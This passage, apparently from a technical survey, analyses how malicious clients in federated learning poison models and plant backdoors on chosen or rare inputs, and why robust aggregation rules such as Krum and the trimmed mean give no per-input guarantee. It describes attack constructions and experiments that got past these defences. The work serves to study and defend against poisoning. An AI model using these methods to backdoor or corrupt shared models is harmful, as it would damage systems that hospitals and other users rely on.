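*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds the change in the margin when each weight in one layer changes by at most a fixed amount. Malicious clients can change all layers at once, so this bound alone does not cover their attacks.

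For changes to a single layer, Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for the smallest change that produces a given set of scores, provided that the later layers are locally invertible. In the final layer, if z is the layer's input, the smallest change that erases the margin has size

margin / (√2 · ‖z‖).

If z has length 10 and the margin is 2, this is about 0.14. The change affects only the weights for the top two labels. With 512 features, there are 1,024 such weights, and they have to move by about 0.004 each (root mean square).

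The margin condition gives the same figure for the final layer, so it isn't loose there. More generally, Evans and Tanner find that their bound for whole networks is of the same order as the exact single-layer results. For trained networks, however, they estimate the sensitivity L instead of proving an upper limit on it. This estimate is useful for predicting how compression affects a network, but it may miss the direction in which the scores change fastest, and an attacker has good reason to look for that direction.

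### Averages and single inputs

A theorem about average loss or accuracy avoids both D and L_x, but it does not identify which inputs get worse predictions, and an attacker may be able to choose them. A bound on accuracy also limits only the net change. For example, if accuracy on 10,000 inputs falls by 0.1 percentage points, 60 correct predictions may have become wrong while 50 wrong ones became correct.

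In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a digit classifier trained with Brave was 97.21% accurate without an attack and 96.74% accurate when two of the ten participants trained on mislabelled data. Over 10,000 test images, that is a net loss of 47 correct predictions. This is a good result for a defence meant to preserve average accuracy, but it does not guarantee the prediction for any particular image.

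A small enough bound on the average loss rules out errors on every input in the average. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because its correct label gets a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.001 over 10,000 inputs adds up to 10, so at most 14 of them can be misclassified. To rule out any errors, the average has to be below about 0.00007. Even a bound that tight covers only the inputs in the average, so it doesn't limit the loss on a patient's new X-ray that appears in no honest client's data.

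Gradient bounds constrain individual predictions even less. If the honest clients hold 100,000 examples in total, one example contributes a hundred-thousandth of its gradient to the average. Even if the model gets that example badly wrong and its gradient has length 10, the contribution is 0.0001. A theorem that allows a final gradient of 0.49, as in the ten-client example, cannot rule out such an error.

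### A bound for every example, between two attacked runs

The stability bounds of Boudou and colleagues come closer to single inputs, because they limit the shift in expected loss on every possible example when one honest training example changes. For λ-strongly convex losses whose gradients never exceed length R, the limit is

(2R²/λ) · (√κ + 1/((n − m)k)).

The second term is the influence of one example among the (n − m)k that honest clients hold, and it shrinks as they collect more data. The first term remains because malicious clients can see what the honest clients send, notice the changed example and respond to it.

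The bound compares a run on the original data with a run where one honest example is changed, and the same clients are malicious in both. It therefore measures how much one honest example matters during an attack. Measuring the effect of the attack itself would require comparing a run with m malicious clients to a run with none. We cannot get from the first comparison to the second by changing one honest example at a time, because a malicious client can send updates that no dataset would produce.

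Assuming deterministic training, a bound of the same form between a poisoned and an attack-free run could guarantee individual predictions. If the attack-free model's logarithmic loss for its predicted label plus the bound were below ln 2, the poisoned model would still give that label a probability above one half, so the prediction could not change.

One of their constructions does show how far attackers can pull a model away from a run that uses only the honest clients. The model has a single parameter w, and the loss on an example z is z·w. Half of the honest clients hold only examples equal to R and the other half only −R, so their mean gradient is zero and honest training would not move w. The robust rule averages the n − m gradients that agree best. If at least a third of the clients are malicious, they can send a value somewhat above R, so that the rule keeps their gradients and discards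 the honest clients that send −R. After T steps, w has moved by

γRT · (1 + ½·√(m/(n − 2m))).

With exactly a third of the clients malicious, the distance D is 1.5·γRT, which grows with every step even though the loss is convex. Convexity alone therefore does not guarantee a limit on D that holds however long training lasts.

Boudou and colleagues note that full gradient descent has no meaningful guarantee of this kind for non-convex losses. They prove one for stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps, but the proof relies on both runs being identical until a client draws the changed example. Malicious clients can act in the first round, so a comparison with an attack-free run cannot rely on this. Boudou and colleagues leave backdoors and other targeted attacks to future work.

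### Convex models with known constants

For strongly convex losses, we can obtain a numerical D using a step from the proof by Boudou and colleagues, who apply it to a different comparison. If the spread of gradients among any n − m honest clients, in the sense used by Allouah and colleagues, is at most G at every w, then the poisoned aggregate is always within √κ·G of those clients' mean. With a small enough step size γ, each round multiplies the distance between the poisoned run and a run that averages only those clients by at most 1 − γλ, then adds at most γ√κ·G. The distance therefore never exceeds √κ·G/λ, which we can use as D.

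The attack-free run stays within the same distance of that run, because the robustness inequality holds for any choice of n − m clients, even when all n are honest. So if the server uses the same robust rule in both runs,

D = 2√κ·G/λ.

Suppose a two-label logistic regression classifier has inputs of length 1 and a penalty on large weights that gives λ = 0.1. Two of the ten clients are malicious, and the server uses the trimmed mean, with its proven κ of 2.67. If G is 0.01, D is about 0.33. Since L_x is 1, an input keeps its label whenever the attack-free model's margin on it is above 0.33, which means the model assigns that label a probability above about 58%. A robust aggregation rule can therefore give a guarantee for individual inputs.

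The result depends heavily on heterogeneity. If G is 0.1, the required margin rises to 3.3, but the best model for the honest data can have a margin of at most about 1.7 on such inputs, so the guarantee would cover almost nothing in practice. Even when all clients draw their examples from the same distribution, reducing G to 0.01 may take up to about 10,000 examples per client. The server also cannot verify G, because it does not see the clients' data.

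The exception has some practical use because it covers regularised linear classifiers, including those that clients train on top of a fixed, pretrained network. It does not cover federated training of the whole network. Methods that compute bounds on the reachable parameters during training, instead of relying on a general theorem, can extend the idea further.

### Recovering the attack-free model exactly

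If D is zero, no predicted label changes, whatever the margin or the network's sensitivity. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) makes D zero by having several machines compute the same gradients. In one version, 15 machines form three groups of five, and every machine in a group computes the gradient sum for the same third of the batch. If two machines are malicious, at least three in each group still send the correct sum. The server takes a majority vote in each group and adds the three results.

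Each update is then exactly what it would have been without the attack, and so is the final model. The method works for non-convex losses, and Chen and colleagues tested it on several deep networks. They also prove that exact recovery with m malicious machines requires computing each example's gradient at least 2m + 1 times on average, which is 41 times for 20 malicious machines.

This is feasible in a data centre, where the operator can send the same examples to many machines. Federated clients, however, keep their data to themselves. If only one client holds an example, only that client can compute its gradient. Each computation then happens once, so the requirement becomes 1 ≥ 2m + 1, which fails if even one client is malicious. Clients could meet the requirement by giving copies of their data to others, but federated learning is meant to keep that data private. Hospitals that already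 share some records could use the method for those records, but not for records that only one hospital holds.

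## Theorems on the limits of any training rule

DRACO needs copied data, but this does not rule out weaker methods, because a defence can protect a predicted label without recovering the attack-free model exactly. But several theorems limit what any such method can achieve, no matter how the server combines the updates.

### Raising the chance of an error

Whether honest training mislabels a given input x depends partly on chance, because it depends on which examples the clients happen to have collected. Let μ be the probability that a run without attackers mislabels x. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove that for any training rule, m malicious clients out of n can raise this probability to about

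μ^(1 − m/n).

| Chance of error without an attack | With 10% of clients malicious | With 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.316 |

When one client in ten is malicious, the attack raises an error chance of 0.001 to 0.002, and a chance of 0.1 to about 0.125. It cannot cause an error that honest training never makes.

The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers studied how much dishonest players can bias a group's coin toss. Here the label of x takes the place of the coin. When a malicious client must send a message, it draws a candidate from the distribution it would use if it were honest, simulates the rest of training as if everybody were honest, and checks the label that the simulated model gives x. If the label is wrong, the client sends the candidate. Otherwise it draws again. Every message it sends is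 one that an honest client could have sent, so a filter for impossible or extreme values cannot stop the attack.

For example, suppose two clients each toss a coin, and the model mislabels x only if both get heads. The chance of an error is 1/4. If one client is malicious and always reports heads, the chance rises to 1/2, which is (1/4)^(1 − 1/2). The formula is also exact for n clients when an error requires all of them to be unlucky. If each client is unlucky with probability r, the chance of an error is r^n without an attack and r^(n − m) when m clients are malicious. So no attack can guarantee a larger rise against every training rule.

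The proof uses records of everything the clients send during training. If all clients used this attack, every record that leads to an error would become 1/μ times as likely, and the other records would never occur. The factor 1/μ is a product of one factor per message, and when only m clients are malicious, only their messages contribute factors.

If the m malicious clients are chosen at random, each factor enters the product with probability m/n, so the geometric mean of the product over all possible choices is (1/μ)^(m/n). The arithmetic mean is at least as large. On average, each record that leads to an error therefore becomes at least μ^(−m/n) times as likely, and the total probability of these records rises from μ to at least μ^(1 − m/n). An attacker who can choose the best group of m clients does at least as well.

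The attack still works if malicious clients tamper with only some of their data. If they alter each example with probability p, the exponent becomes 1 − p·m/n. If p is one half and one client in ten is malicious, a chance of 0.01 rises to 0.0126.

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, claimed a larger rise, to μ + (m/n)·(1 − μ). By that formula, if one client in ten were malicious, a chance of zero would become 0.1. The always-bird program is a counterexample, because it never mislabels a bird. The mistake is in a step that assumes μ^(1 − m/n) is at least as large as μ + (m/n)·(1 − μ), when it is never larger. The main theorem of the 2018 version supports only a rise to μ^(1 − m/n), which is all the 2019 version claims.

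The attacker must be able to draw samples from every honest client's distribution and see how each round changes the global model. It must also know any random choices the server makes when combining the messages. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend these assumptions by analogy with cryptography, where security is defined against an attacker who has all the information that might leak.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. With μ = 0.01, the first malicious message takes about 100 simulated training runs on average. To come within 0.001 of the bound when training involves 1,000 messages, the proof that the attack runs in polynomial time allows about 2.3 trillion attempts per message. The theorem is therefore better evidence of what no defence can guarantee than of what attackers are likely to do.

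The theorem only weakly limits per-input guarantees when honest training rarely mislabels x. The probability μ is an average over the datasets honest clients might collect, whereas a per-input guarantee concerns one input and one collection of datasets. Suppose the clients collect their data independently, 1% of honest runs mislabel x, and one client in ten may be malicious. The attack then succeeds with probability of about 1.6%, so a correct label for x can have a valid certificate in at most 98.4% of cases. The voting certificates of Cao and colleagues are consistent with the theorem because they leave some inputs and some datasets uncovered.

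### How small a weight change can plant a backdoor

A backdoor typically targets inputs that honest training would get right almost every time, so an attack that only amplifies existing errors is of little use. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) instead uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that a trained model mislabels after a small change, such as faint noise added to a photo. The paper proves that if such changes to the input exist, a limited change to the weights can make the model mislabel the unaltered input.

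The theorem covers fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, and assumes that no layer's weights can make a vector longer. The attacker has a list of t target inputs and a list of clean inputs whose outputs should stay the same. For each target, adding some vector shorter than ε to the input makes the current model predict the label the attacker wants.

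Now pick one layer, with weights W, and write down the vector that enters this layer for every input on the two lists. If these vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), then there are new weights W' for that layer which give every target the attacker's label and leave the outputs for all the clean inputs exactly as they were. They satisfy

‖W' − W‖ ≤ ε·√t / ρ,

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix that has these vectors as its rows. It is close to zero when one vector is nearly a combination of the others.

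To see why, let z be the vector that enters the layer for a target. The altered version of the target gives z + e, where e is shorter than ε because the earlier layers do not lengthen differences between inputs. The attacker needs W'z = W(z + e) for each target, so that the later layers receive what they would have received from the altered photo and produce the wrong label. The attacker also needs W'z = Wz for each clean input. These conditions are linear equations in W' − W. Linear independence ensures that they have a solution, and the smallest solution satisfies the bound.

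An example with two features shows why ρ matters. A final layer with weights (0.1, −0.1) predicts "car" when its score is positive. A clean input with features (1, 0) scores 0.1, and a target with features (1, 0.5) scores 0.05. Lowering the second weight by slightly more than 0.1 makes the target's score negative and leaves the clean input's score at 0.1. If the target's features were (1, 0.05), much closer to the clean input's, the second weight would have to fall by more than 1.9 to make the target's score negative.

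Backdoors are therefore easier to plant on inputs that differ from the clean ones. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the weight change, which grows as the targeted inputs get closer to clean ones. They use this bound to justify attacking rare "edge-case" inputs in their experiments.

The independence condition limits how many inputs the two lists can contain. A layer that receives 512 numbers can have at most 512 independent input vectors, so the lists together can contain at most 512 inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, has 50,000 training images. The theorem does not ensure that inputs outside the lists keep their labels, so an attacker that uses a narrow layer may also damage predictions it wanted to preserve.

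A backdoor exists whenever the model gives the attacker's label to at least one input, because changing the target into that input counts as an adversarial change, although ε may be huge. The theorem is useful because it relates the size of the weight change to ε and ρ. When ε is small and ρ is not, a small weight change is enough, and a parameter guarantee that allows a change of that size cannot rule out the backdoor.

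But the theorem proves only that such weights exist, not that malicious clients can move the model to them under a robust aggregation rule. The rule may allow a large enough shift but not in the right direction, or honest updates in later rounds may undo the shift.

Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which is an unsolved problem. Their conclusion is reasonable if the goal is to show that no backdoored weights exist near a given model, but it is too strong for defences that keep training from reaching those weights. For example, DRACO returns exactly the model that training would have produced without an attack, even if that model has many adversarial examples.

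### Why checking the finished model is hard

Wang and colleagues prove that detecting backdoors after training is hard in general. Even if the server had a function g that gives the correct output for every input, deciding whether the trained network f differs from g on any input would be NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

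The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three alternatives each. Wang and colleagues translate such a list into a network and a reference function that differ on some input exactly when the list has a solution. A fast and fully reliable backdoor detector could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice are hard to find. Under its definition, every difference between f and g is a backdoor, including ordinary mistakes. A server that only has to check whether a particular mark on a photo changes the label has an easier problem.

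Wang and colleagues' second argument is about searches that follow gradients. They construct two functions that differ only in a tiny region of the input space. Suppose one function is zero everywhere, and the other is zero unless the average pixel value exceeds 3/4. If an input has 1,000 pixels, with values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls in this region is below 10^(−54). Both functions are flat outside the region, so no gradient leads a search toward it.

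The proof sketch in the paper's main text sets the threshold at 1/2, which about half of all inputs exceed, but a higher threshold such as 3/4 repairs the argument. Real photos are not random pixels, however, so a defender may have a good idea of where to search. A defender can also avoid the search by using a training method that comes with a proof.

### How much poisoned data a learner can tolerate

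Learning theorists study when such a method can exist. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, consider an attacker who knows the test input in advance and replaces any b of the N training examples. The attacker's budget is therefore measured in examples instead of clients. They assume that some rule in a known class, such as the linear classifiers, labels everything correctly, and that without an attack, a learner with enough examples could find a rule with as low an error as desired.

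They prove that if b grows more slowly than N, a learner can still reach any desired accuracy with enough data, and can also certify its predictions. A simplified learner that trains on only √(N/b) randomly chosen examples shows why the growth rate matters. The chance that any of them is poisoned is at most √(b/N). With a million examples, 100 of them poisoned, the learner trains on 100 examples, and the chance of contamination is at most 1%.

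As the poisoned share shrinks, the subset grows and the risk falls. If the attacker controls a fixed 1% of the data, the subset contains ten examples and the bound on the risk stays at 10%, no matter how much data there is.

This learner fails against an attacker who can predict which examples it will keep, and it gives no certificate. To address both problems, Gao and colleagues train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by majority vote. The resulting classifier may be more complicated than any in the original class, since a majority vote among linear classifiers need not be linear.

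When b is a fixed share of N, no such general guarantee is possible. Gao and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, an attacker with a fixed share, however small, can push the expected error towards 100% in the worst case.

A geometric argument explains how so few examples can do so much damage. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and the correct label is the sign of w·x, where w has length 1. Most inputs lie close to the boundary, with w·x typically around 0.01 or −0.01. To attack x, reflect w to get

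w' = w − 2(w·x)x.

Since w'·x = −w·x, the new rule gives x the opposite label. But w' is about 0.02 radians from w, so the two rules disagree on only about 0.64% of all inputs. The attacker relabels the training examples on which they disagree. The training data then match exactly what they would be if w' were the correct rule, so a learner that does well on clean data will usually mislabel x.

For this distribution, Gao and colleagues find that learning a linear rule remains possible only if the poisoned share is small compared with 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Among the models they tested on real data, the more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. They suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier to change the prediction for one chosen input.

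Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, work out the lowest error that a learner can guarantee for every distribution. If some rule in the class is perfect and the attacker can replace a share β of the examples, this error is proportional to

V·β.

Here V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It equals d for linear classifiers through the origin. A small poisoned share therefore does limited harm in low dimensions, and the attacker can push the error towards 100% only when d is at least of order 1/β.

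A class with V = 21 shows why the error cannot be much lower. Suppose the class can label 21 inputs in any way, and 20 of them each make up just under 1% of the data, while the last makes up the rest. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can replace every copy of one rare input with a copy that has the opposite label. The training data does not show whether the attacker changed the label, and the other inputs' labels provide no information about it. If both labels are equally likely to be correct and the attacker flips the label half the time, the learner can do no better than chance. It gets about half of the rare inputs wrong, for an error of about 10%.

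Poisoning does more damage when no rule in the class is perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show that in that case, for any deterministic learner, some attack can raise the error to at least twice that of the best rule.

These formulas describe worst-case distributions, so they do not imply that poisoning will ruin every network trained on real photos. On evenly spread inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the tolerable share is on the order of 1%, whereas the worst-case formula gives 0.01%. V is also typically very large for neural networks, so V·β quickly exceeds 1 and stops being informative.

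The results also do not transfer directly from corrupted examples to malicious clients. If all n clients hold equal amounts of data, m malicious clients control a share m/n of the examples, but they cannot choose which ones. In the example with 21 inputs, the attacker replaced every copy of one input. If those copies are spread evenly over a hundred clients, one malicious client can change only about 1% of them, and the server can still learn the correct label from the other 99. If one client holds all the copies, that client can carry out the attack alone. A malicious minority's influence on a prediction therefore depends on how the data are divided among the clients.

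### An honest client with unusual data

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and nine of them see similar patients. The tenth sends updates that pull the model in another direction. It may be an honest hospital that treats a disease the others rarely see, or a malicious one that sends exactly the updates such an honest hospital would send. The server receives the same numbers either way, so any given aggregation rule produces the same model in both cases. But the model should learn from the tenth hospital's updates only if the hospital is honest.

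Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use this argument to prove a lower bound on the error of any training algorithm. In a version with one parameter w, nine clients have the loss w²/2, and the tenth reports gradients that fit the loss w²/2 − w. If the tenth client is honest, the average loss is w²/2 − 0.1w, which is lowest at w = 0.1. If it is malicious, the honest clients' loss is lowest at w = 0. The algorithm cannot tell these cases apart, so its best choice is w = 0.05, which is off by 0.05 either way, and neither more rounds nor a better aggregation rule can reduce that error.

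In general, let a share m/n of the clients be unusual, and let their gradients differ from the others' by a. The optimum then has a gradient that differs by a·m/n between the two cases. If heterogeneity is at most G², as in the theorem by Allouah and colleagues, a can be as large as about G/√(m/n), so the difference can be about G·√(m/n). Any model is off by at least half of this in one of the two cases, so its squared gradient there is at least

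(m/n)·G²/4.

For strongly convex losses, the excess loss is at least of order (m/n)·G²/λ, where λ is the curvature.

When the malicious share is small, the best rules have κ proportional to m/n, so the 4κG² error left in the theorem by Allouah and colleagues matches this lower bound up to a constant. That error is therefore unavoidable in general. It can vanish even when honest gradients differ, if they differ only in proportion to the length of the average gradient, as in the theorem by Ruan and colleagues with G = 0. In that case, the honest clients can all share an optimum.

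Karimireddy and colleagues bound a loss and a gradient, but their argument also applies to labels. Suppose only the tenth hospital has data that help decide whether a certain kind of scan shows disease A or disease B. A per-input guarantee against one malicious client requires the label of such a scan to stay the same whatever the tenth hospital sends. A method can satisfy this guarantee by ignoring the tenth hospital, but it then gives the same label whether that hospital's honest records point to A or to B, and is wrong in one of the two cases.

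Robust rules can make this mistake in practice. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, Krum never selected updates from honest clients that held correctly labelled photos of one airline's planes, because those photos made their updates unusual.

The argument extends to several informative hospitals. Suppose four hospitals have relevant records, and the guarantee must hold against two malicious clients. If two hospitals report A and two report B, either pair could be malicious, so the truth could be A or B. The guarantee would require the model to answer correctly in both cases, but it receives the same data in each. With five informative hospitals, at least three always report the truth, so the majority is correct.

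A method therefore needs at least 2m + 1 clients with relevant data to learn a label and guarantee it against m malicious clients, unless it has other evidence. DRACO needs 2m + 1 copies of each gradient computation for the same reason. A server with its own trusted scans, or a consortium that audits its members' records, could need fewer clients. Without such evidence, a consortium that wants protection against two malicious hospitals can get no useful guarantee for a disease that only four of its members treat.

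## Experiments in which robustly trained models change their predictions

The limits above apply to every training rule. To see how Krum, the median and the trimmed mean behave in an actual training run, researchers since 2018 have simulated federated training on public data, made some clients malicious and checked what the resulting model predicts. Any predicted label that changes under attack is a counterexample to a per-input guarantee.

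### One chosen image

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tried to change the predicted label of a single image. They randomly divided Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothes and shoes, among ten clients. The clients trained a small convolutional network together, but one was malicious and tried to make the model classify a particular sandal as a sneaker. Random division favours the defender because it makes honest updates similar, so an unusual one is easier to detect.

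With Krum, the server selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model came to label the sandal a sneaker. With the coordinate-wise median, the model gave that label with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The model still performed well on the test images in both runs.

Krum's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only the average loss, and one sandal among 60,000 images adds almost nothing to that average. The malicious client also trained on its ordinary data, so its update resembled the honest ones. Plain averaging would have shrunk that update to a tenth of its size, but Krum selects one client's update and applies it at full size. Bhagoji and colleagues add that neural networks generally do not meet the conditions of either theorem.

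Baruch and colleagues ran a similar test in *A Little Is Enough* (2019), with 51 clients, 12 of them malicious. They trained a small network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and attacked one training image at a time. The server used the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then averages the middle values for each parameter. The model gave that image the attackers' label in more than 95% of rounds, including those in which it was most accurate overall.

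On the digits, an operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen it fall by less than one percentage point, from 96.1% without an attack to 95.3% or 95.4% with one. The 2020 survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* listed Krum, the median and Bulyan as defences against untargeted but not targeted poisoning.

### Rare inputs and few malicious clients

In those experiments, at least 10% of clients were malicious. Wang and colleagues, whose theorem concerns small weight changes that plant backdoors, tested five tasks. They report that controlling 0.5 to 1% of clients is enough to plant a backdoor when the attacker picks inputs that honest clients rarely or never hold.

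| Data | Model | Clients (per round) | Chosen inputs and wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | VGG-9 | 200 (10) | Southwest Airlines planes, labelled "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | LeNet | 3,383 (30) | Sevens from old Swedish church records, labelled "1" |
| ImageNet photos | VGG-11 | 1,000 (10) | People in certain ethnic dress, with an irrelevant label |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | LSTM | 1,948 (10) | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled negative |
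| Reddit posts | LSTM | 80,000 (100) | Sentences about Athens, completed with negative words |

The first three models are convolutional networks, and an LSTM is a network for sequences such as text.

Wang and colleagues tested five defences on the CIFAR-10, digit and tweet tasks: Krum, MultiKrum, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), a cap on the length of each update, and a little random noise added to the global model. One of the ten clients in every tenth round was malicious, so 1% of all updates were malicious. Attackers who could send any update got past all five defences if they kept the update close enough to the current global model.

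Attackers who could only supply bad data were less successful. On CIFAR-10, they got past the cap and the geometric median, but Krum and MultiKrum blocked them because training on the mislabelled photos produced unusually long updates. On the tweets, they also got past MultiKrum, but not Krum. However, Krum could strengthen the unrestricted attack, because whenever it selected the malicious update, it discarded all the honest updates from that round.

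If no honest client has photos of Southwest planes, a bound on the honest clients' average loss does not limit the model's loss on photos of them. Honest clients that have such photos pull the model's predictions back towards the correct label. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong.

This may also explain why Bhagoji and colleagues found bad data harmless in their setting. Their malicious client trained on 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal image, but the nine honest clients had many other sandals in their data, and under plain averaging the global model still labelled the image correctly.

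### Honest clients that Krum rejects

In the experiment, ten honest clients held Southwest photos, and Krum never selected any of them. MultiKrum occasionally accepted them, but only when several took part in the same round. Their similar updates were then close to one another, which gave each a better score.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. One honest client also held 588 correctly labelled photos of planes from the airline WOW, and a malicious client held photos of Southwest planes labelled as trucks. With Krum, the backdoor failed, but the model was also poor at recognising WOW planes. The model trained with plain averaging recognised WOW planes better but also learnt the backdoor.

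Even if Krum came with a per-input guarantee, it would be of little use for many WOW planes, because the guaranteed label would be wrong. Random noise had a similar drawback, since larger amounts stopped the backdoor but reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on ordinary photos.

Discarding unusual updates can also lower average accuracy. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 without any attacker, using 1,000 clients with different mixes of classes. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, MultiKrum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. MultiKrum therefore barely lowered average accuracy, but we can't infer from this how it affects predictions on rare inputs, which are too few to move the average.

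### Losses of overall accuracy

Baruch and colleagues also tried to lower accuracy across the board. On CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the 51 clients sent values one standard deviation away from the honest mean, well within the ordinary spread of honest values. The model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean, but only 28% under plain averaging. (These must be relative losses, since the model was only 59.6% accurate to begin with.)

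The theorems allow shifts of this size. Allouah and colleagues later proved a bound for the ordinary trimmed mean, a close relative of the variant in this experiment. Their bound allows 10 malicious clients out of 51 to move the aggregate by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the honest updates in every round. That standard deviation is large when clients train on small batches of varied photos.

The earlier example with eight honest values and two malicious clients shows how plain averaging could have come out best. If both malicious clients send 0.8, the lowest honest value, the plain mean is 1.00 and the trimmed mean is 0.983, while the honest mean is 1.05. The trimmed mean moves further because it discards 1.2 and 1.3, the honest values that would have offset the attack. If the malicious clients send −100 instead, the plain mean is useless, so there is no reason to prefer it when the attack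 can't be predicted. Baruch and colleagues make the same point about their own result.

Fang, Cao and colleagues tested a wider range of data in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and tailored the malicious updates to the aggregation rule under attack. The table gives the share of test examples the model got wrong with and without an attack, when the attackers knew only the data and models of their own clients.

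| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 14% → 72% | 12% → 23% | 13% → 19% |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 11% → 75% | 6% → 14% | 6% → 28% |
| Clothes and shoes, neural network | 16% → 90% | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Colorectal tissue images, neural network | 29% → 73% | 17% → 69% | 17% → 57% |
| Breast cancer measurements, neural network | 3% → 17% | 2% → 14% | 3% → 17% |

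Attackers who also knew the honest clients' data did more damage, raising the error of logistic regression under the trimmed mean from 12% to 52%. On average, therefore, at least 4,000 of the 10,000 test digits went from being classified correctly to being misclassified.

The logistic regression result matters most for the theorems because they come closest to covering that model. Fang and colleagues explain that the proven error rates leave out constant factors, so the actual error can quadruple while the rate still holds. The experiment also violated Yin and colleagues' assumption that all clients draw from the same distribution, because about half the examples of each digit went to one particular tenth of the clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cites these attacks when it warns that the guarantees may depend on assumptions that learning problems often do not meet.

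Keeping the model from the round with the lowest test error helped a little. The digit network's error under attack was then 69% with Krum, 12% with the trimmed mean and 11% with the median. Flipped labels did far less harm than specially designed updates, with final-round errors of 10% for Krum, 7% for the trimmed mean and 16% for the median. Even the designed updates had an effect only when more than 10 to 15% of the clients were malicious.

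### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are six to eight years old, but newer attacks still get past defences, and some need fewer resources. In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor planted by a single malicious client that takes part in a limited number of rounds. The backdoor still worked after 1,000 further rounds without that client, whereas conventional backdoors typically faded after 100 to 200. The attack makes the network represent inputs containing the backdoor's trigger much like ordinary members of the target class, so the malicious model differs less from honest ones and is harder to detect.

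In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) used malicious clients that never communicate with each other. Each client sees only its own device and the global models it receives, and does not know the server's aggregation rule. Across six datasets, their untargeted attack succeeded against five robust rules and three other defences. A server with some trusted data of its own can limit the damage, but Mouri et al. object that a federated server is not supposed to hold client data.

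Defenders are also still publishing new rules, such as *EnCAgg* (2026), which clusters updates to counter poisoning that changes over time. These rules are hard to compare, partly because researchers often treat defences against model poisoning and data poisoning separately, as the benchmark *SoK* (2025) notes. A rule that works well against flipped labels may still fail against updates designed by an attacker.

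### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, half of whom worked at Google, argue that most attack papers assume far too many malicious clients. Google's Android keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Phones cost about $25 each to buy, and renting or building a network of hijacked ones requires evading security software and hiring engineers to keep the malicious code up to date. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make more money from bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control that many, but would probably control the server too.

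They estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000. They base these figures on earlier surveys and discussions among specialists.

They then tested attacks, including stronger ones of their own, on three datasets:

- FEMNIST, handwritten characters, with a LeNet network, 34,000 clients and 50 per round
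- CIFAR-10, with a VGG-9 network, 1,000 clients and 25 per round
- Purchase, shopping records, with a fully connected network, 5,000 clients and 25 per round

With MultiKrum, the trimmed mean or a simple cap on the length of updates, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point at the realistic shares of malicious clients, and usually by less than one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a 5,000-round run with 0.1% malicious clients, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and the cap lost less than five points. The cap also takes much less computation. At 10% malicious clients, it did better on FEMNIST than the trimmed mean, even though it lacks the trimmed mean's convergence theorem.

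To model groups of companies or hospitals, they simulated 50 organisations that collect data from users, some of whom submit poisoned data. The poisoned data had no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test malicious organisations, which they consider unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. That seems reasonable for a group of banks, but it is based on a judgement about incentives rather than an experiment.

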